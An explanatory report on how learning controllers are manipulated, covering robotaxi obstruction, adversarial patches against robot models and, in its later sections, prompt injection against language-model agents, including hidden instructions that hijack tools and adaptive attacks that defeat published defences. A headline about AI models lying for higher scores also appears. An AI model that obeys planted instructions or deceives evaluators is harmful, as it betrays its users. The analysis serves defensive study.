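Suppose a charging site is learning what price a delivery company will pay to charge its van each day. Each charge is worth 10 to the company, and the price is 8, so the company loses 2 if it refuses to charge today. If the site then concludes that its price is too high and lowers it to 5 from tomorrow, the company gains 3 more per day. If the company values a gain on any day at 90% of the same gain a day earlier, the future gains are worth 27 today, which is more than the 2 it loses by refusing.

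Haghtalab and colleagues make such bluffs unprofitable by delaying the controller's response to what it learns. If the price falls only after $D$ days, the bluff is worth $30 \times 0.9^D$, which is less than 2 once $D$ reaches 26. In general, suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and let $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the agent's effective horizon. A delay of

$$D = \big\lceil T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\delta) \big\rceil$$

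rounds ensures that a rational agent never gives up more than $\delta$ in any round to mislead the controller. For $\delta = 0.1$, the delay is 47 rounds if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 691 if $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent who values the future as much as the present could outwait any delay.

The result assumes that the agent knows the learning algorithm and that the designer knows $\gamma$, although Haghtalab and colleagues drop the assumption about $\gamma$ for pricing and for security games like the patrol. The controller must also tolerate responses that are only nearly optimal for the agent. The simplest way to add the delay is to run $D$ copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by $D$. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues found a better method with regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma$, so the agent's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

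A learning controller can also lose the advantage of moving first. If another player commits to a strategy, a low-regret learner will settle on the best response to that strategy and so become the follower. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes earlier work showing that, under mild conditions on the game, a player who knows the learner's payoffs can use this to obtain almost the full Stackelberg payoff, the most a player can get by committing first when the other best-responds.

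According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a player can earn more than the Stackelberg payoff against some learners that guarantee only low regret compared with the best fixed action. Mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose past average is clearly worse than the best one, are vulnerable to this, but learners with low swap regret are not. Swap regret measures how much a learner could have gained by consistently replacing one of its actions with another, for example by braking instead every time it accelerated.

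These results concern games with a fixed table of payoffs, so they don't apply directly to a car or a power grid. But the online controllers described earlier have the weaker kind of guarantee, which compares their performance with that of the best fixed rule. Low regret is therefore not enough to show that a controller is hard to manipulate.

People may also learn from experience how to change their features. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers applicants who learn this way and points out that the usual regret guarantees may mean little for them, because an applicant can choose from a very large or even infinite number of changes.

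### What a designer can do

A designer can commit to a rule that accounts for how people will respond to it. At the charging site, a fixed reserve of 6.67 gives a loss of 33.3, compared with 37.5 under retraining. The designer has to keep to this reserve even though a larger one always seems better given the latest demand.

Committing also requires an estimate of $\varepsilon$, which can come from past retraining data. Raising the reserve from 6.67 to 8.89 raised average demand from 13.33 to 14.44, or by half a unit per unit of reserve, so the estimate is 0.5. If demand is noisy, the designer may have to try reserves that are further apart and accept some extra loss while doing so. A rough estimate can be good enough. If $\varepsilon$ is really 0.8, the reserve of 6.67 that is best for an estimate of 0.5 has a loss of 48.7, compared with 46.3 for the best reserve and 76.5 for the stable one.

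Another option is to change the incentives so that people respond less. If a booking fee cut $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.25, the lowest possible loss would fall from 33.3 to 23.5. Retraining would settle at a loss of 24.0, so the designer would have little need for a model of the drivers. The fee is worthwhile if it causes less than 9.8 per hour in other losses. Drivers who would have come anyway also have to pay it, like the families who had to buy books.

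Randomising works only if people can't see the outcome before they act. If the thief can see which bay the robot is guarding, the random patrol lets him gain 1 on three quarters of nights and 3 on the rest, an average of 1.5. He would gain only 1 if the robot always stayed at bay A. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) models applicants who see the chosen classifier before they change their features, so the randomness no longer hides the rule when they act. Random rules may also treat identical people differently, which many institutions could not justify.

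Hiding the rule altogether is less reliable. Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks, that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions, and that regulations sometimes require disclosure.

Updating slowly protects against bluffs but delays the response to real changes. Suppose the site uses the best reserve for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and basic demand rises from 10 to 14. Keeping the old reserve adds 2.7 to the loss each hour, or about 125 over a delay of 47 hours. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a related trade-off. Each new deployment changes people's behaviour, so deploying too often can prevent convergence, but a learner that never deploys cannot reach a stable rule.

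A controller can delay learning without delaying feedback. For example, the site can cut the power as soon as a cable overheats while changing its prices and reserves slowly. But people can also exploit a fixed feedback rule, and delayed learning gives them more time to do so.

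## What do people do to driverless cars on public roads?

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Its software is meant to stop it from driving into a person or obstacle, and passers-by soon learn this. They can then stop the car by getting in its way, without touching its sensors or knowing anything about its code. Some people do this to save a few seconds at a crossing, some to protest or amuse themselves, and a few to get at the passenger. Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and has nearly 4,000 cars (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*).

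### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco to protest against the city's use as a testing ground. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* opens with an incident in which the car's lights flashed orange and it stayed where it was. The activists expected it to remain there until someone removed the cone. KQED counted dozens of such incidents over a few months.

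It is less clear why a cone has this effect. Cuthbertson writes in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. But Waymo told Stumpf (2023), in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, that the activists had misunderstood how its cars work, and neither Waymo nor Cruise answered KQED's questions about the cause. Neither company published a count of incidents, though Cruise told Electrek (2023) at the end of August that the number had already fallen significantly.

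Cones were also used in a longer series of attacks in Denver, where Waymo began carrying passengers in September 2026. According to the police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, a man stopped his Toyota in front of the cars, surrounded them with cones so they could not move, and threw eggs at them. A Waymo investigator told a detective that there had been about 30 incidents. Waymo sought charges in seven.

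The district attorney's office first called the attacks a civil matter because they had caused no damage, but it later began collecting evidence of possible damage. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still deciding in early December whether the man had committed a crime. Attack of the Fanboy puts the total cost at about $2,000, while Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to between $24,000 and $60,000 if all 30 incidents required the same cleaning.

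Anyone can throw eggs at an ordinary taxi, but its driver could get out and move the cones. The man's motive is unknown, but Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* points out that his car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. His attacks were strategic if he was losing fares, and adversarial if he just wanted the cars to fail.

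San Francisco prosecutors had reacted differently to a case with visible damage, charging a man with four counts of vandalism in August 2025. According to SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he allegedly put a cone on one Waymo's sensors and, on another day, stamped on the windscreen of a Waymo with a passenger inside until it caved in. The two cases suggest that only immobilising a driverless car carries much less legal risk than breaking it, although two cases in different states are weak evidence.

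### People in the road

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, arrived on the streets of Austin in September 2026. The Greek motoring site 4troxoi describes a video of a man who hides behind a pole and jumps out in front of a Cybercab, apparently to find out whether it will stop. It stops, and he tries again. A Jeep caught behind the Cybercab has to change lanes quickly. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports dozens of similar clips. These are second-hand accounts of videos that people chose to post, so they do not show how often anyone tries this or whether the car always stops.

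Some people stop the car to reach the person inside. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo, and one demanded the phone number of the woman in it. The car stayed put for several minutes until they gave up, according to Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her*. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* quotes later *Washington Post* interviews with four Waymo passengers, who described harassment or apparent threats from people who followed, blocked or tried to enter their cars.

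In a longer incident in San Francisco in January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside, according to the local news site SFist. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not take control of it remotely. The car stayed stopped while the man was close and drove off once he had wandered far enough away.

Five people on electric bicycles surrounded another passenger's Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open the doors. He told the *New York Times* that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the car's cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked and made him hand over his phone or wallet.

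People can also interfere with a fleet through its booking system. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026) reports a prank in which 50 cars were ordered to the same street. Better driving software would not have prevented this, because the prank exploited how cars are assigned to customers.

### Playing chicken at a crossing

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) predicted some of this behaviour before robotaxis were common, using an economic model that treats a crossing as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the car each benefit from going first, but both do badly if neither gives way.

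The table shows a version with illustrative numbers. Each cell gives the seconds lost by the pedestrian and then by the car, with a collision counted as a million seconds for each.

| | Car keeps going | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 10, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 | 0, 10 |

There are two stable outcomes in which each side's choice is certain. Either the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going, or the pedestrian steps out and the car yields. With human drivers, pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted, as Millard-Ball (2016) explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. If a driver fails to stop with probability $p$, the pedestrian's expected loss is $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ from stepping out and 10 from waiting, so stepping out is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 1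 in 100,000.

A car that always yields makes $p$ zero, so the pedestrian steps out every time. The car has committed to a rule first, which can be an advantage, as in the Stackelberg games of the previous section, but this rule lets the pedestrian win. Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. A man who jumps out from behind a pole may not leave that distance, and then the car cannot stop in time, however cautious its software is.

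Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres because pedestrians would cross at will. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his three possible outcomes. Pedestrians might take over the centre, with cars dropping passengers at its edge. Cities might respond with fences and fines, or people might go back to driving themselves because human drivers would get through faster. None of these has clearly happened so far, but the prediction is about cities where most cars drive themselves. Robotaxis still share the road with human drivers who might not stop.

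### Testing the game with a real vehicle

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the single choice into a series. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point, and at every turn each chooses to move one square or two. Arriving first saves time, but both incur a fixed penalty if they are there at the same time. The best strategy for each is partly random. The chance of slowing down at a given turn rises towards one half as the two get closer, but neither ever becomes certain to yield. The small remaining risk of a collision gives the other a reason to slow down.

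In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried this strategy on a small self-driving vehicle with 27 volunteers, who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps from tile to tile. A person on board could stop the vehicle at any time. Soni and Fox recorded 572 moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these cases and the vehicle in 43%.

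The volunteers became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts, but the penalty that best fitted their behaviour was only 3 seconds. A penalty that small would deter someone from trying to save one second only if at least a third of attempts incurred it. Anyone would give up more than 3 seconds to avoid a real collision. Soni and Fox suggest that the penalty partly reflects discomfort at the vehicle coming too close, and that the volunteers also knew the vehicle was slow and its operator would intervene.

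The operator had to make three emergency stops. In all three cases, the volunteers said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three incidents are few, but they are the most direct experimental evidence here for Millard-Ball's prediction, since the volunteers were more aggressive because they knew the operator would stop. The experiment did not include a comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show how much the random strategy helped.

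Soni and Fox also cite an earlier video analysis for the claim that people quickly learn they can push in front of such vehicles. In five of the simulator studies covered by *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), the car slowed down in every trial, which may also have taught participants to step out at once instead of taking care.

### Floods, roadworks and a police line

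Many robotaxi failures involve inputs that nobody intended to affect the car. Westword reports that a Waymo in Denver got stuck among cones and lane closures on Colfax Avenue in August 2026. Its cameras would have picked up much the same objects as in the egg attacks, but these cones marked a real closure. On 4 July, after a fireworks show in San Francisco, Waymos blocked junctions and held up some people for more than three hours. Small adds that at least two drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* also lists power cuts among the situations that can leave robotaxis blocking traffic, as has happened in San Francisco.

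A police operation on 6 November 2026 belongs partly to both groups. California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that others could clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo approached the stopped line and edged towards a gap, and the officers swerved a patrol car into its path. The roadblock applied to all traffic, but the officers aimed the swerve at the Waymo, and it worked because the car would not force its way through. People can use this predictable caution to stop a car whether or not they have a good reason.

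The official responses differ in a way that matters for design.

| Input | Aimed at the car? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded streets, 2026 | No | Waymo recall |
| Closed roads and construction zones | No | Waymo recall |
| Smoke at an emergency, 2026 | No | Zoox recalled over 100 vehicles |
| Collision with a fire engine, 2023 | No | California made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet |
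| Traffic break on Interstate 280, 2026 | Only the final block | No reported citation |
| Cones in San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | Waymo threatened to notify police |
| Cones and eggs in Denver, 2026 | Yes | Undecided in early December |

The recalls in the table, listed by Engadget, came after cars kept driving when they should have stopped. (Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company.) Westword reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles twice in the summer of 2026. By contrast, when people obstructed cars that stop too readily, the result was at most a police matter. If this pattern holds, developers have a strong reason to make their cars more cautious and much less reason to make them hard to exploit.

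By early December, InsideEVs, which published Stumpf's report on Denver, had also reported another Waymo recall over the cars' handling of human instructions. According to its headlines, Waymo had also withdrawn from all US highways after a ban in California. Attributing either to the Interstate 280 incident would be a guess.

### Crash figures and missing counts

The best crash figures favour Waymo. Engadget reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo itself reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. These results do not apply to every robotaxi, since Tesla's had more crashes than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

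Waymo's cars have been in more than 1,600 collisions with a police report since 2020, according to Westword. Three were fatal, and Waymo's car was not considered at fault in any of them. In two of the three, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in standing traffic and once as it slowed to turn. These two crashes show why making a robotaxi brake for fun also endangers the people behind it, although neither involved a prank. Sudden stops also hurt people inside the car, and were the most common cause of injury among test drivers, according to a TechCrunch investigation that Engadget cites.

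These crash figures don't measure how often people exploit the cars, because a Waymo trapped by an attacker for six minutes has not crashed. In 2024 Waymo called incidents like the harassment in San Francisco "exceedingly rare" among 100,000 trips a week, but Futurism's report gives no number to support this. One man in Denver caused about 30 incidents in under three months, against a fleet of just over 100 cars. Obstruction is therefore easy to repeat, but the harm in the documented cases is mostly delay, cleaning and fear. If the crash figures are roughly right, this harm is much smaller than that of the injuries Waymo's cars avoid.

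### What yielding less would cost

A car could discourage people from stepping out by sometimes refusing to yield. In the crossing game, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision is enough to deter someone who wants to save ten seconds. But some people, such as a child chasing a ball, step into the road by mistake. If a million people a year did so in front of such cars, the cars would hit about ten of them. Deterring someone who wants to save a minute would require six times the risk, and the cars would then hit about 60 people a year.

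The threat would also fail against much of the behaviour described above. Someone who blocks a car with a cone need not stand in its way, and a car that drove through cones would endanger road workers. An attacker who wants to trap a passenger may accept a much larger risk than a pedestrian in a hurry. SFist asks whether the car in the January attack should have pulled away even if it might have struck the man or a bystander. A human driver could make that decision and be held responsible for it afterwards, whereas a company would have to write the rule in advance for every car it runs.

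Soni and Fox's results suggest a milder option. If people dislike having a vehicle come close, a car could creep forward to make blocking it unpleasant without threatening to hit anyone. SFist reports that Waymo's cars already drive somewhat more assertively than before, but remain very cautious near crossings. Creeping might work on people who are impatient, but it is less likely to move someone who knows the car will stop before touching them. It also leaves less room for error if that person stumbles.

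Cities can also change people's incentives without changing how cautious the cars are. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, but these restrict every pedestrian, including the many who have never tried to exploit a robotaxi. Penalties for deliberately trapping a car would be narrower, but they would require prosecutors to treat the obstruction itself as an offence, which Denver's prosecutors had not done by early December.

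## Are robots and software agents built on language models harder to mislead?

People stopped robotaxis by using traffic cones or standing in the road. Two newer kinds of learned controller also follow instructions in ordinary language, which gives outsiders another way to influence them. The first is a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket", and returns the arm's next movements. The second is a language-model agent, which controls software. It receives text and returns either a reply or a call to a tool, such as a web browser or an email account.

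Robots and software agents built on language models start from large networks trained on text, or on text and images, from many sources. This broader training might make them harder to mislead than the Go programs and simulated wrestlers, which each trained on only one game.

Robots and software agents also work in a closed loop. When a robot moves a cup, the next image shows the cup in its new place. When an agent calls a tool, the surrounding program adds the result to the text so far, and the model reads all of it before choosing its next action. For the agent, the true state is the contents of the inbox, files and accounts, and the observation is whatever the tools return.

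Much of that observation is text that someone else wrote. An attacker who wanted to falsify the lane keeper's readings had to get between the sensor and the controller. But anyone can send an email or publish a web page, and an agent that opens it receives exactly what the author wrote. Similarly, a robot's camera can pick up a sign that someone has put on a wall.

### Adversarial objects in front of robots

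Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a sphere with an optimised surface pattern in a robot's field of view and tested two vision-language-action models, Pi0 and RDT, in simulation and on real robots. The sphere reduced average task success by 31.2% to 39.9%, and success fell almost to zero in complex scenes.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a patch, a small optimised picture, against a real robot, with 50 trials per condition. The patch cut the robot's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The attacker needed recordings of only the opening part of a run, but also needed partial access to the model.

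The robot failed in more than a quarter of these trials even without an attack. An unfamiliar object can also cause failures just because it is unfamiliar. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) separates these effects for another model, OpenVLA, on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks.

| What is in view | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal scene | 23.5% |
| Ordinary patch | 39.5% |
| Optimised patch, attacker without access to the model | 79.3% (physical patch), 86.0% (simulated patch) |
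| Optimised patch, attacker with full access | 100% |

An ordinary patch raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and optimising the patch added another 40 to 60. An earlier attack that also worked without access to the model reached failure rates of only 39.3% with physical patches and 42.3% with simulated ones, about the same as an ordinary patch. Without that comparison, a reader might have credited the earlier attack with failures that any patch would cause.

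Changes in lighting, camera position or the wording of an instruction are out-of-distribution inputs, and their effect depends on their size. Finding out whether they do as much harm as an attack requires testing both on the same model and tasks. The nearest equivalent here is the ordinary patch, which did far less harm than the optimised ones. But Korkmaz's results for game-playing policies suggest that a model that resists optimised patches may not cope with a tilted camera.

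*Hidden in Plain Sight* also describes a demonstration on a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the researchers brought the printed patch into view, the arm moved as the attack intended and then stayed still. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is only one demonstration, but the repeated switching is hard to attribute to chance.

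Some robots instead use a general vision-language model to plan and a separate program to carry out the plan. *ADVEDM* (2025) altered the images given to four such models and connected the models to a real robot arm. Its two attacks succeeded 68.8% and 64.5% of the time. Earlier attacks distorted the whole scene, so the models replied that the objects were not on the table. The newer attacks change the apparent content more selectively, which presumably gives an operator less warning.

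These results give no sign that broad pretraining protects robots. But Pi0, RDT and OpenVLA all date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The studies also measure what a capable attacker could do, not how often anyone would leave such an object in a kitchen or warehouse.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF with hidden text that makes an email assistant delete its user's messages. NIST, the American standards institute, also calls this agent hijacking. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules.

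The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the model still has to distinguish which instructions to follow. Ignoring every instruction in a document would make the agent less useful, because the document may contain instructions it needs, such as the steps for filling in a form the user asked it to complete.

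Prompt injection can be strategic as well as adversarial. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hide requests for a favourable review in their papers, in case a language model reviews them. They want a good review and don't care whether the reviewing system otherwise works well.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers once tested defences mainly by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

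| Defence against prompt injection | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the trusted text (Spotlighting) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text (Prompt Sandwiching) | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering with a separate detector (PIGuard) | – | 71% |
| Comparing the agent's actions with those in a second run without the user's request (MELON) | – | 76% to 95% |

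The higher figure for MELON assumes an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

Training on examples of attacks failed here much as it did for KataGo. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, such training gave meaningful protection only when new attacks were optimised during training. Even then, it protected only against the kind of attack used.

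Filters can also make an agent less useful. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but the agent completed only 54.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 89.5% without the filter. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter on, more often than fixed attacks did without it.

### One attempt and many attempts

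An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attack independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. A model that resists 99% of attacks may therefore give poor protection to an inbox that receives hundreds of hostile emails.

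But real attempts are not independent. Suppose one task in ten has a weakness that each attempt exploits with probability 10%, and the other nine are safe. The average success rate is again 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker has broken only the weak tasks, or 10% of the total. Repeating attacks therefore achieves less than the formula predicts when the weaknesses are concentrated in a few tasks, although an attacker who learns from each failure can do better.

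Published results show both effects. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's later figures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed attack and then adapting it, for up to 64 attempts in total.

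| Model and test | First attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |

On the first attempt, attacks succeeded about a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, but after the attackers adapted, they succeeded on more than twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5. The other five agents failed on 79% to 95% of tasks after the attackers adapted. Even the ranking of models can therefore be wrong when a test uses fixed attacks.

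Attacks succeeded less often when the goal was to change something in an application than when it was only to alter the agent's answer. The success rates for changing an application were 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5, which are still high for an agent that can spend money or delete files.

### Models from late 2026

Public contests supply many of the attacks that developers now use in tests. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan organised with the British and American governments' AI safety bodies and several AI companies. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model.

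Gray Swan then built benchmarks from attacks like these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 of the attacks. Gray Swan also publishes a tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quote figures from it.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Source of the figure |
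|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

Small differences between rows mean little because the tests did not all use the same attacks and settings, as the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show. The gap between the best closed models and the bottom two, both open-weight models that anyone can download and run, is far too large to explain this way. All the figures rely on attacks from one company, so the models could share a weakness that its contests have not found. Such percentages are also not the probability of a breach in actual use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection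 Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's own tests.

In a harder test, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a group of cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts to make a model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. They used 100 invented scenarios and switched off the defences that Google normally adds around its models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

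| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared completely safe until the attacker was as capable as it was. An unchanged model that passes this year's tests may therefore fail next year against more capable attackers.

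The attacks in this test mostly asked for harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model can refuse a harmful action because it is harmful, without detecting that the instruction came from an untrusted source. Although one such action may do little damage, they argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful one.

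*On Task, Off Track* (2026) supports the view that models rely partly on how suspicious a request looks. On one benchmark, attacks with a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task succeeded within three attempts 2.3% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% against Claude Opus 5. When the goal was a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rates rose to 32.4% and 7.5%. When the goal was close to the user's task but harmful, they were only 5.7% and 2.8%. An attacker is therefore more likely to get an agent to book the wrong flight than to empty a bank account.

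### Do training and reasoning help?

The best evidence that training helps is the improvement between generations of models. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker that searches for new prompt injections. In its internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would fall from 98% to 19%. This training is close to what Nasr and colleagues recommended, because the attacks change as the model improves. But OpenAI used the same family of attackers for training and this test. The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is proportionally smaller but more convincing, because those attacks came from outside the company.

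General ability does not seem to be enough to make an agent hard to mislead. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on ordinary benchmarks, yet they failed in almost every one of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. *INFUSE* (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 19.6% across many models and found no consistent advantage for newer or more capable ones. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of attacked runs, the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

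Reasoning might make a model harder to mislead, because a model that works through a task step by step has a chance to notice that an instruction did not come from the user. The comparisons between model generations cannot confirm this, because training and reasoning improved together. Kurakin and colleagues ran the models under attack with a high level of reasoning, and the open-weight ones still failed. Reasoning can also help an attacker that can read it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack when its reasoning was hidden from the attacker, but only 92% when it was visible.

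Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of small variations on the same attack, so its size is a poor guide to how much it covers.

### More ways in

A more useful agent usually reads more kinds of material, and the same model can be much easier to mislead in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in the graphical interface, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of cases even with safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding and about 31% in a web browser, both before safeguards.

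Developers can sometimes close such a gap. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic ran the test itself, and agents also read other people's text outside the browser.

Agents are also easier to mislead when users leave more to their judgement. In *AutoDojo*'s simulated banking tasks, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully, and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action open. A planted request to pay someone else conflicts with an instruction to pay £40 to a named person, but it looks like part of the job if the user has asked the agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

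Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied whether finding and fixing attacks can keep up. Suppose that $N$ attacks are possible, that each round of testing finds any given unfixed attack with probability at least $\epsilon$, and that every fix works and lasts. The chance that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is then at most

$$N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

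With a million possible attacks and $\epsilon = 1\%$, about 1,700 rounds are enough to fix them all with 95% probability. If the set of attacks keeps growing because the agent receives longer documents or new tools, testing still eventually fixes each attack, but there may always be another that it has not yet found. The theorem also assumes that fixes last, which is doubtful for neural networks because later training can undo earlier protection. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to keep testing, but it does not show that an agent is safe at any given time.

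## Can a controller detect unusual inputs and respond safely?

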